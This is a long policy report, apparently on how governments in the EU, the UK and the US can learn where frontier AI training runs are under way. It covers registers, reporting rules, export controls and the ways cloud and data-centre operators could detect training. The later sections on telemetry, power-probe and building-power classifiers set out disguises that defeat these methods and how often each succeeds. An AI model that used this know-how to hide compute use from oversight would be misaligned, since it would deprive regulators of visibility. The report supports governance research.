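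NIS2 generally applies to medium-sized and large companies, regardless of their data centres' megawatt capacity. These are companies with at least 50 staff, or with both turnover and assets above €10 million. Nearly any company running a large commercial data centre should meet this test, since the buildings alone cost far more than €10 million.

Data centre and cloud providers must register their name, type of business, contact details, the addresses of their main and other legal establishments in the EU, the countries where they provide services, and their ranges of internet addresses. National authorities pass most of this to the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, which keeps a central registry. Providers have three months to report changes. They don't have to list their data centres or report the capacity of each one.

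A government might not supervise the data centres on its own territory. NIS2 places a provider under the jurisdiction of the country where it has its main EU establishment, which is usually where it makes its cyber security decisions. A company that makes those decisions in Dublin and runs a 300 MW site in Spain would answer mainly to the Irish authorities. Spanish officials could ask to see its entry in ENISA's registry, but would learn only that the company provides services in Spain.

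The EU's incident rules resemble the UK's. Operators must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. Under the Commission's detailed rules for the digital sector, a data centre incident is significant if, for example, the service becomes completely unavailable, its availability is limited for more than an hour, or someone compromises physical access to the building. Planned maintenance doesn't count. As in the UK, these events have little to do with whether a training run is under way.

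The EU treats owner-occupied sites very differently from the UK. Under the preamble to NIS2, "data centre service" should not include in-house data centres that a company owns and operates for its own use. A developer's private training campus could therefore fall outside the category, whatever its size. If the developer sold access to its models over the internet, it might count as a cloud provider, but its registration would describe the company rather than the campus.

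The Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which deals with physical threats such as sabotage and floods, adds almost nothing to what data centre operators must report. Governments had until July 2026 to identify the organisations that provide essential services in 11 sectors, including digital infrastructure. But the directive exempts digital infrastructure from its main duties on risk assessment, resilience and incident notification, because NIS2 already covers the sector. A government can go further in its own law, but it would still have to explain why a site that only trains models provides an essential service.

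### The energy register

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires a yearly report on every data centre whose installed IT equipment demands at least 500 kW, except sites used only for defence or civil protection. It covers data centres that companies run for their own use, which NIS2 may leave out. The UK's proposed threshold for these sites is 10 MW, 20 times higher.

A Commission regulation adopted in March 2024 lists what operators must send to a European database.

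| Subject | What the operator reports | What it suggests about AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, owner, operator, location, type of data centre, date it began operating | Where a run could happen and who controls the building |
| Size | Installed IT power demand, total floor area, computer room floor area | Upper limit on computing, and how densely packed the machines are |
| Electricity | Total use, use by IT equipment, renewable energy, battery capacity, services to the grid | How heavily the computers worked over the year |
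| Cooling | Water use, drinking water use, heat reused and its temperature, air temperature setting, refrigerants, local climate | Hints of liquid cooling |
| Computing | Capacity of servers and of storage | Less than it seems, for AI chips |
| Traffic | Bandwidth and data sent and received | Whether the site exchanges much data with the outside world |

These reports describe computing better than a security register does because energy officials trying to reduce electricity use need to know how much equipment a site has and how heavily it is used. A contact list is enough for someone responding to a cyberattack, who needs to know whom to call.

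Suppose an operator reports 30 MW of installed IT power and 184 GWh of IT electricity use in a year. Its computers drew an average of 21 MW, or 70% of installed power. If they were all H100s working at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, they would have performed about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If they were all Rubins doing 8-bit training, they would have performed about ten times as many. An official couldn't tell which figure was closer, because operators don't have to report what kind of chips a site has.

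The server capacity field is a poor guide to how much AI training a data centre can do, because it uses a performance measure from the EU's server efficiency rules that mainly tests ordinary processors, memory and storage. A cabinet of GPUs could have a modest score and still do thousands of times as much AI training as a cabinet of ordinary servers. Replacing or supplementing this field with a count of each model of AI chip would be a small change to the form, and the most useful one for visibility.

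Some of the other fields could help officials identify likely AI sites. Dividing installed IT power by the floor area of the computer rooms gives the power density, which is much higher in AI halls than in ordinary ones. Liquid cooling also tends to produce warmer waste heat than air cooling. If a site combined high density, warm waste heat and little outside data traffic, it would be worth asking the operator about it. A site with one AI hall and nine ordinary ones would look much less unusual, because the figures are averages for the whole site. A site running AI models that answer users' questions in text also sends little data for the electricity it uses, so these clues are more useful for finding AI chips than for determining whether they are used for training.

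The reports come too late to reveal a run in progress. Operators send each calendar year's figures by 15 May of the next year. If a developer started a two-month run in early January 2026, the government might not receive the figures until May 2027, more than 14 months after the run ended. The register is more useful for the next run at the same site, because officials would already know the site's capacity and owner.

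Compliance was poor in the first round of reporting, due in September 2024. The Commission received reports on fewer than 800 data centres, a little over a third of the number it thought the rules covered. The deadline came only six months after the Commission adopted the detailed requirements, and several countries hadn't yet put the directive into national law, so the rate may improve as operators get used to reporting. But officials looking for frontier training can't assume that only small or badly organised companies failed to report, because an operator with a secretive tenant has more reason than most not to.

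The Commission and national governments must also keep figures for individual sites confidential as commercially sensitive, so the Commission publishes only totals for each country and for the EU. A national energy ministry could therefore hold a good description of a training campus without the officials responsible for AI ever having seen the data. Sharing it with them might require a change in the law, because companies supplied the figures for an energy rating scheme.

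The British and European duties compare as follows.

| Duty | Existence of a run | Place | People behind it | Size | When the government learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK registration, once in force | No | Operator's address | Operator | Only that the site exceeds a threshold | Up to three months after designation |
| UK incident report, once in force | Only by chance | Affected service | Operator, perhaps affected customers | No | Within 24 hours of discovering an incident |
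| NIS2 registration | No | Company addresses and countries served | Provider | No | After the company starts providing the service |
| NIS2 incident report | Only by chance | Usually the affected site | Provider | No | Within 24 hours of discovering an incident |
| EU energy report | No | The site's locality | Owner and operator | IT power and yearly electricity | By May of the following year |

### Applications that come earlier

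In both the UK and the EU, officials can learn about a site before construction when its developer needs something from them. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for British MPs, describes two such routes. A developer can ask for its project to be treated as nationally significant infrastructure, in which case a minister, not the local council, decides on the planning application. It can also seek faster access to the grid under the Data Centre Covenant, a voluntary scheme the government published in October 2026. To qualify, "strategic" data centres must meet tests on matters such as environmental standards and investment in skills.

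These applications reach central government early and can come from British companies using domestic funding, which foreign investment review often misses. They would also stand out, because the country's total data centre capacity is only about 2 GW and the government has designated five AI Growth Zones for sites that can support more than 500 MW. The obvious improvement would be to ask applicants for the Covenant's benefits who will use the computers and whether they expect to train large models. A developer with a good grid connection and a supportive council could still avoid both routes.

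The EU may get a similar opportunity through the Cloud and AI Development Act. The Commission announced plans for the Act in April 2025, aiming to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The plans included simpler permits for data centres that use resources efficiently. If applicants had to state their planned IT load, chips and main user in exchange for a simpler permit, a government could know these facts a year or more before the first energy report. Operators would need to confirm them when the building opened.

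The EU's other recent proposals would mostly reduce paperwork. The digital simplification package of November 2025 would let companies report an incident once, through a single portal run by ENISA, instead of separately under NIS2, data protection law and several other rules. In January 2026, the Commission proposed amending NIS2 to lighten the burden on smaller companies. The single portal could help officials notice that several incidents involved the same data centre, but it would collect the same kind of information as existing reports do. Developers' duty to notify the EU of their largest models is separate and comes from the AI Act.

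## How has the US sought information on large computing clusters?

The United States has most of the world's largest AI data centres but no register of them. From October 2023 to January 2025, a presidential order required companies to report large training runs and computing clusters to the federal government. President Trump revoked it before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed rules. Since then, the government's best legal source of information about large clusters has been its chip export controls, which mainly cover sites abroad.

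### Critical infrastructure policy without a register

US federal policy recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including information technology. As with the UK's designation of data centres, this status mostly affects which officials pay attention to a sector and doesn't require a data centre's owner to tell anyone that the site exists. Some federal regulators keep lists of what they license, such as nuclear reactors, but the US has no general law like Australia's SOCI Act, which requires owners of critical assets to register them.

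The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is responsible for the information technology sector, relies largely on what companies choose to share. A 2015 law encourages them to share details of cyber threats by protecting them from some lawsuits. JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* (2025) notes that this law doesn't require companies to report attacks. The law reached its ten-year limit and lapsed in October 2025, and Congress at first revived it for less than three months.

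The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies to tell CISA about substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, once CISA issues a final rule. According to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), the rule was due in autumn 2025. CISA missed that deadline and a later target of May 2026. In July, Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported that CISA was aiming for September, after a funding lapse had delayed meetings with industry. The rule was still pending on 4 September, when Fein, Skeath and Leslie wrote in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) that it might finally be taking shape.

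Even a finished CIRCIA rule would give the government little information about training, because CIRCIA covers events that jeopardise computers or data "without lawful authority". An ordinary training run wouldn't count, as in Australia. CFIUS, which reviews foreign acquisitions, can't normally review new sites, so the government had to look to other laws.

### The 2023 order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence. The Act's best-known use is to make suppliers fill government orders first, but section 705 also lets the President demand reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony.

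The order required reports on large computing clusters. It also required AI developers to report on "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping people build weapons.

Until the Commerce Department wrote more detailed conditions, the duty on developers applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The duty to report clusters applied if the machines were in one data centre, were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical top speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The networking condition helped exclude ordinary data centres, which may hold many computers that can't exchange data fast enough to train one model together.

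The two main thresholds are well matched. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, a cluster just at its threshold would take 29 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the other threshold. In 2023 such a cluster would have needed about 101,000 H100s and 140 MW of power, based on the chips' speed on 16-bit numbers. The first building at Abilene would have met the cluster threshold.

A threshold in FLOP per second covers smaller buildings as chips improve, unlike one in megawatts. With NVIDIA's current Rubin chips, a cluster would reach 10²⁰ FLOP per second at about 63 MW if officials counted 16-bit speed, or 14 MW if they counted 8-bit speed. The operator of a 30 MW site full of Rubins would therefore have to report it only if officials counted 8-bit speed. The order didn't specify which speed to use, though its reference to the theoretical maximum suggests the faster one.

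### The proposed quarterly reports

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a proposal in the Federal Register (2024) to require regular reporting under the order. Companies would email BIS on the 15th of January, April, July and October if they were conducting a training run or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the companies would have 30 days to answer.

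This could have given the government early knowledge of a run, because a company's plans would have triggered the report. A developer that intended in April to start training in September would have had to report it on 15 April, about five months ahead. The same notice would have covered the first building at Abilene, which opened in late September 2025. By April, satellite images could already have shown the construction site for almost 11 months, but the company filing the notice would have known what computers were going inside.

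Because notices are due quarterly, a developer could finish a short training run before having to report it. Suppose a developer decides on 20 April to train a model on an existing cluster, starts on 1 May and finishes at the end of the month. Its next notice would be due on 15 July, six weeks after the run ends, and BIS might not receive answers to its questions until mid-August. BIS could have prevented this by also requiring notice a week or two before any run above the threshold.

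BIS's questions had to address four subjects:

- training under way or planned, and how the company protects it from attack
- who owns and possesses the model's weights, and how they are protected
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave
- other information about the model's safety and reliability, or about risks to national security

All four items on the list mainly concerned models. They omitted a cluster's location and computing power, although the order specifically required companies to report both. The list was open-ended, so BIS could have asked for them anyway, but the final rule would have been stronger if it had named them.

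The reporting duty would have applied to American citizens and residents, organisations formed under American law, and individuals in the United States. At Abilene, Oracle would have reported the cluster because it owns the chips, and OpenAI would have reported any large training run. BIS could then have checked the two reports against each other. Crusoe, which provides the building, probably wouldn't have had to report.

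The reporting requirement also covered American companies' foreign branches. If Anthropic had trained a frontier model in a rented Australian data centre, it would have had to tell the US government, even if no Australian law required it to tell Australia's. A foreign developer renting American chips over the internet might not have had to report, in which case BIS would have learned about the cluster from its owner but not about the training run.

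Once a company had reported something, it would have had to file again in each of the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new to report. Officials could then have distinguished a company that wasn't training a large model from one that had forgotten to file.

BIS estimated that complying would take companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. It thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If 15 did, each would have spent about 330 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time, which is a trivial amount of time for a company training a frontier model. The number of companies would have grown as runs above 10²⁶ FLOP became common, but BIS planned to update the thresholds.

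BIS invited public comments until 11 October 2024, particularly on how often companies should report, how the agency should collect and store their answers, and where to set the thresholds. It called the information "extremely sensitive", yet proposed to receive the first notices by ordinary email. It also suggested raising the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some clusters. The proposal dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre, so it could have covered training runs spread over several buildings. But it still referred to "data center networking", so it was unclear whether a cable between two distant campuses would count.

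### What companies reported, and whether the power survives

BIS began collecting information before the new rule, sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models. The Federal Register notice confirms that BIS received information in response, but doesn't give the companies' names or answers. The Defense Production Act prohibits BIS from publishing what it collects unless the President finds that secrecy would harm national defence.

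The survey probably revealed more about models than about clusters, because a company that owned a large cluster but developed no models might not have received it. BIS's estimate of "between zero and 15" companies is vague for an agency that had run a mandatory survey eight months earlier. BIS may have been protecting confidential answers, or it may not have known the number.

The quarterly reporting requirement never took effect. In November 2024, AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the proposal as unfinished (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). President Trump revoked the order, the proposal's main basis, on 20 January 2025.

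The revocation didn't change the Defense Production Act, so another president could order similar reports without a new law, as long as section 705 was in force. Congress renewed that section in 2018 until 30 September 2025, and it has depended on further extensions since then. Unlike Australia's register, a reporting system built on section 705 could end because a president withdrew the order or because Congress failed to renew the section in time.

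### Was the Act stretched too far?

Critics of the order argued that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to keep the armed forces supplied, not to oversee commercial software. Section 705 lets the President collect information needed to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. BIS has long used it to survey industries about their employment, suppliers, finances and production. A permanent duty to report safety test results looks more like regulation of a dangerous product than a study of supply. The order's definition of a dual-use model supports this reading, because it is based on the harm a model could do rather than on its use to the armed forces.

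Two Supreme Court decisions strengthened the objection. In 2022 the court held that agencies need clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. A company challenging the AI reporting requirement could have cited both.

BIS answered that AI models were already part of the defence industry. Manufacturers use AI in aircraft, missile launchers and equipment for intercepting signals, and BIS expected dual-use foundation models to improve such products. The government therefore needed to know how many companies were building these models or had the hardware to do so. It also needed to know how safe and secure the models were, because a weapon that depends on an unreliable or easily hacked model may fail or cause an accident. In addition, BIS argued that the defence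 industry had to prepare for enemies using the same models.

The wording of the Act helps BIS. It allows the President to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" from any person, and its definition of national defence includes homeland security. The order also required companies only to provide information, not to obtain a licence or stop training, so a court might not have thought it important enough to need especially clear permission from Congress.

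BIS has the strongest case for collecting information on clusters. The number, location and capacity of a country's largest computing sites are facts about its industrial base, like the number of shipyards or steel mills, and officials would need them if the armed forces ever had to requisition computing power. Notice of large training runs is a little harder to defend, but officials could still learn from it what the industry can produce and when. The case is weakest for tests of whether a commercial chatbot could help an amateur make a biological weapon, because the results are mostly useful for deciding whether the chatbot is safe to release.

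A narrower rule, limited to each cluster's location, owner, computing power and planned large runs, would therefore have been easier to defend in court and would still have covered the five facts that make up visibility. The order was revoked before a court could rule on its broader requirements.

### Export controls as a source of information

BIS also decides who can buy advanced American chips abroad. When an exporter needs a licence, its application has to state the type and number of chips, who will receive them and what they will be used for. BIS therefore has this information before the chips arrive. Australian and British officials would not routinely learn the type or number of chips from their registers.

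In September 2024, BIS created a programme for foreign data centres that wanted regular shipments of chips. An approved site could receive them without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, its operator had to describe its customers and security, report to BIS and accept visits from American officials. This is more than any of the infrastructure laws described so far require of an ordinary data centre. Operators had a strong reason to cooperate because they could hardly build a large AI site without the chips.

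BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or the AI diffusion rule, would have gone much further. It required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions for trusted buyers, and gave approved data centre companies either "universal" or "national" status. Under the guidance in BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources*, the owner of the computing hardware was to submit the application. This was a sensible choice for visibility, because a landlord often doesn't know which chips its tenants have installed.

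The diffusion rule also set quotas for most countries. BIS measured them in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, each country in the middle tier could import 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, and could double this by reaching an agreement with the US government. To enforce the quotas, BIS would have had to keep a running total of the chips in each country, which would have given it something close to a world register of AI hardware, excluding chips made without American technology.

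Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, but that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Some older controls remained. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips are going to a third country.

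BIS now asks who will use chips remotely as well as who is buying them. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China, but attached conditions to the licences. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, applicants must, among other things, describe how the recipient checks its customers' identities. They must also name any intended remote users that are based in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or have a parent company there.

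### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't import advanced chips could legally rent them abroad, for example in Malaysia. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, narrows that exception and formally rescinds the diffusion rule. In its press release, BIS (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the new rule.

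The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the exporter knows that the site will supply a "significant" volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. American export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million TPP, at one data centre or across several that work as a unit.

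The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. These would draw roughly 1 MW and take more than ten years to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run. To finish such a run in nine months, a developer would need about 10,700 H100s, 14 times the threshold. The rule should therefore cover any Chinese frontier run on rented American chips abroad, along with many smaller jobs. A customer could stay below the threshold by renting 700 chips at each of 16 unconnected sites, but it would struggle to train one model on all of them.

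A data centre's owner or operator must also apply for a licence if the site starts selling significant computing power to a Chinese company, even long after its chips arrive. Sites that were already doing this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

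These are the main disclosures that export controls now require about large clusters.

| Who must disclose | When | What BIS learns |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter sending chips to an overseas site that will serve Chinese companies on a large scale | Before shipment | Chips, destination and intended use |
| Overseas data centre that starts serving such companies | Before it provides the service | That the site has these customers, and which chips they will use |
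| Overseas data centre that already served them | In time to get a licence by 17 February 2027 | The same, for an existing service |
| Exporter sending chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Before shipment, if it needs a licence | Chips, recipient and intended use |
| Exporter sending chips to an American-owned company in those five countries | As the rule's reporting conditions require | Details of a shipment that needs no licence |
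| Applicant to sell H200-class chips to China | With the licence application | Recipient's customer checks and certain remote users |

Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must also investigate who owns their customers. They don't report most of what they find to BIS, because a site with no Chinese customers generally doesn't need to apply for a licence. A French or Saudi developer could rent 100,000 chips at such a site without BIS learning of it through this rule, although BIS may already know about the chips from an earlier licence.

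The rule could also discourage operators from disclosing information. An operator that applies has to admit that it serves Chinese companies, and Morrison Foerster warns that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether some past arrangements of this kind were legal. An operator that fears punishment for old contracts may prefer to end them quietly. BIS would then have restricted access, as it intended, but would learn less about what those customers had trained. The details could still change, because the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

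From a licence, BIS would also know that a Chinese company planned to use 20,000 GPUs in Johor, but not necessarily whether it planned to use them for training or inference. The rule applies only when a chip is exported or changes use abroad, so an American company appears in reports to BIS if it puts 50,000 GPUs in Malaysia, but not if it puts a million in Texas. Nor does the rule apply to a cluster in Virginia rented to the Chinese company, though a separate proposal on identifying cloud customers would cover that case.

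### Energy surveys

The US government may get a list of domestic data centres through energy policy, as the EU did. On 25 March 2026, the Energy Information Administration, which produces the government's energy statistics, announced pilot surveys of 196 companies in Texas, Washington state, and the area covering northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA 2026). The questions cover energy sources, electricity consumption, and the characteristics of each site and its servers.

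These pilots can't produce a complete list. Companies don't have to answer, and those that do need to describe only one data centre in the region. A company with a training campus could describe one of its ordinary sites instead.

A mandatory survey will probably follow the pilots. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley asked for one in March, and in a reply published by Warren's office (2026), the agency said it planned to develop the survey with public notice and comment. The agency intended to finish the pilots by 30 September, according to a Senate statement reposted by Capitol Releases. Since the law requires at least 90 days of public comment on a new survey, companies probably won't have to answer before 2027.

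In early 2024, the US Energy Information Administration tried to skip the usual comment period for an emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners' electricity use. An industry group and a mining company sued, and a federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey. The agency then abandoned it and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. AI companies could bring a similar case if the agency skipped the comment period for a survey of data centres.

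How much the new survey reveals about training runs will depend on its questions. Annual figures for electricity use, like those collected in the EU, would arrive too late to reveal a run in progress. But the agency already runs a mandatory survey in which power stations of 1 MW or more report the location, owner and capacity of each generator, including planned ones, and it publishes most of the answers. If it asked data centres for the same facts, along with the number of AI chips they held or had ordered, the United States would have a national list of possible training sites, including some where construction had not begun.

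## Can cloud and data centre operators tell what their customers are training?

A company that rents out AI chips knows how much computing each customer buys and can often work out that a customer is training a large model. A company that rents out only the building knows much less. Technical measurements can detect a training run only once it has started, so a government that wants earlier notice has to rely on contracts and orders for chips.

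### What each company can see

A colocation landlord, whose tenants bring their own machines, knows each tenant's name, the length of the lease, how much power the tenant has reserved and how much it draws. The tenant may also have asked for liquid cooling, which suggests AI chips. But the landlord has no access to the software on the machines, and may not know who uses them if the tenant rents them out.

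The power readings give some clues about whether a tenant is training a model. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training runs that keep thousands of chips at or near full power for days or months, with occasional drops to 20–25% of full power within seconds. Power use during inference varies more randomly. If a tenant drew 28 MW day and night for two months, apart from a few sharp drops, the landlord could reasonably suspect training, but couldn't rule out other steady work, such as cryptocurrency mining.

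A dedicated server provider owns the machines and rents each one whole to a single customer, which installs its own software. The provider knows how many chips the customer has, what type they are and how the network connects them. The network can help show whether the customer is training a model, because training one takes fast links across the whole cluster. A company serving a finished model to users can run many separate copies, each on a small group of chips, so it has less need for fast links between groups.

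A cloud provider usually manages the machines with its own software, so it can collect more data. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, providers already hold customers' names, payment details and login addresses, and bill them by the chip-hour (one chip reserved for one hour). They also monitor power use and network traffic across each cluster to keep it working. Some record how busy each chip and its memory are. Six commercial providers confirmed in interviews that they often use such data to improve their services.

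A customer can give a false name or pay through a shell company, but it can't easily hide how many chips it rented, because the provider owns them. It can disguise how it uses the chips, though this usually slows training. Providers normally can't inspect the customer's code, training data or settings, so only the customer knows exactly what it is training.

### What a bill can prove

A provider can calculate the most computing a customer could have used for training, even without knowing what the customer actually did, by multiplying the customer's chip-hours by the chips' speed. *Governing Through the Cloud* calls this compute accounting.

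The number of chip-hours a training run takes depends heavily on the type of chip. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, a 10²⁶ FLOP run takes about 70 million H100-hours, but only 4 million Rubin-hours if the developer uses 8-bit numbers. A customer that bought half a million Rubin-hours could not have completed such a run on them even at 100% utilisation. A rule that set its threshold in chip-hours would therefore need a separate figure for each type of chip, or a formula for converting chip-hours to FLOP.

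A provider can get a more accurate figure by measuring how hard the chips worked, using counters built into them. Both methods give only an upper limit for any one training run, because the customer may have used some of its chip-hours for experiments or for serving users.

### Distinguishing training from inference

*Governing Through the Cloud* lists several signs of frontier training. The customer uses tens of thousands of chips and keeps them about equally busy throughout. The chips exchange data in regular patterns, which depend on how the engineers have divided the work, and little data enters or leaves the cluster. Low outside traffic isn't proof of training, though, because running a text model for users doesn't produce much either.

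Early experiments with automatic classifiers were promising but had limited relevance. One classifier told apart AI workloads with ten model designs with 95% accuracy, using a public dataset of more than 3,000 workloads. *Governing Through the Cloud* cautions that researchers mostly created the test workloads themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

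More recently, Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, directly tested whether training can be distinguished from inference and other work. They sampled nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second across 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Their classifier correctly judged whether a chip was training a model 98.2% of the time, and wrongly flagged about 3% of other jobs as training.

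The researchers also disguised training in 20 ways, for example by mixing it with inference or making it resemble cryptocurrency mining. When they tested the classifier on disguises it had not been trained on, its accuracy averaged about 92% but fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of the workloads that trained a model on several chips at once. This is encouraging, but the largest machines tested had only eight chips, and a frontier cluster has thousands of times as many.

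A cloud provider can collect these readings itself, but a company that hosts dedicated servers has a harder job because the customer controls the software and could send it false readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 AI models and 25 kinds of other work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. It recognised training mainly by the change in the pattern of power use when the chip updates the model's weights.

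Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28–69%. The classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time, even when it had not been trained on that disguise. It caught the fourth only 48–88% of the time, until the researchers added a rule that looked for a brief, deep dip in power. The fourth disguise relied on LoRA, a method that adjusts a small part of an existing model, so it would not normally help a developer hide the initial training of a frontier model. The main drawback of the probe is that an inspector needs physical access to the chips and probably has to keep monitoring them on site.

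A landlord could instead measure the power of a whole building. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for a rhythm that training produces. All the chips calculate at high power, then exchange their results at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. The cycle's length drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so they used a method from sonar that follows a signal as its frequency changes. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

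At that rate, a meter that checked a site every five minutes would raise about three false alarms a day when nobody was training there. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined readings over a whole day and lowered the false alarm rate to 0.1% per run. They still caught at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise they found, which varied the amount of work in each cycle. In small-scale training, that disguise also increased the compute needed to produce an equally good model by 93–267%.

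The landlord would need a meter that takes at least two readings a second. A billing meter that records total use every half hour would miss the rhythm. The method can also misclassify other repetitive work as training, and Kimpson and colleagues tested it only on simulated power data. Their main results assume that nothing between the chips and the meter smooths out the power swings. Data centre and grid operators already treat these swings as an engineering problem, so some sites may install batteries to reduce them, which would also weaken the signal.

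False alarms matter less if the provider checks only its largest customers. With a 3% error rate, a provider that tested 10,000 customers who weren't training would wrongly flag about 300. If it tested only 20 customers with very large clusters, it would expect fewer than one false alarm per round of checks. A regulator could also respond to an alarm by asking the customer about it, which is much less harmful than accusing the customer of breaking the law.

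*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they converge. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Generating those answers is the same kind of computation as serving users, so a cluster may spend much of a training run doing what looks like inference. A classifier tested on older training methods may fail to recognise such a run as training.

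### Know-your-customer proposals

Even a perfect classifier wouldn't identify the people behind a run. Banks have to verify their customers' identities, and Microsoft suggested similar rules for AI computing. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) worked out how such rules could operate. It proposed covering customers that buy roughly as much compute as it took to train GPT-4, and reviewing the threshold regularly. The review would be essential, since a 30 MW site full of Rubin GPUs could now complete a run of that size in about three days.

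The provider would calculate each customer's total computing use from its chip-hours. Before a customer reached the threshold, the provider would verify the company's registration, directors and owners, ask what the computing was for, and investigate anyone to whom the customer sublet it. The provider would then watch for changes, for example if a customer that had said it was serving users appeared to be training a model.

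Under this proposal, the provider would keep records on every large customer but report only "high-risk" ones to the government. The warning signs include links to a sanctioned organisation, unclear funding, and a request for far more compute than the most advanced models normally need. The provider might therefore have records of an established developer planning a run of ordinary frontier size without the government hearing about it. A government that wanted visibility into such runs would need reports on every customer above the threshold.

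Egan and Heim acknowledge that a provider may find it hard to verify a customer's stated plans. They suggest starting with the type of cluster, how the customer wants its GPUs connected, and the chip-hours, because customers generally specify these when ordering. The provider also gets this information before training begins.

*Governing Through the Cloud* adds a way to check customers' statements. The provider would first list which of its clusters could train a frontier model. Anyone wanting to use one would have to prove their identity and declare what they planned to do. The provider would compare the declaration with automatic measurements, and investigate further if the two didn't match or the result was unclear.

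Relying on providers for information about training runs depends on their being willing to report accurately. Many leading developers have close financial ties to their providers, as Anthropic does to Amazon, so a developer and its provider may both benefit from hiding a run. The history of banking suggests that governments also need to enforce reporting rules. According to Egan and Heim, American banks largely ignored a law on reporting transactions for over a decade, until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985.

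### The US proposal of January 2024

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and of anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer or had substantial control over it. To work out which customers were foreign, providers would have collected every customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, phone number and IP addresses.

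Providers would also have had to report any deal that they knew could let a foreign customer train a large AI model capable of helping with cyber attacks. The deal would have triggered the duty, so the government could have received a report before the run started. The proposal defined knowledge as broadly as American export law does, so a provider couldn't have escaped the duty by deliberately avoiding the facts. For example, a company that rented 20,000 linked GPUs to a foreign AI developer would have found it hard to claim that it didn't know what they could be used for.

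The proposal covered dedicated servers as well as ordinary cloud services. It treated American resellers as providers and required providers to obtain identity checks and training reports from their foreign resellers. But it didn't appear to cover colocation operators, whose customers bring their own machines. It also required no training reports on American customers, because the 2023 executive order dealt with American developers separately.

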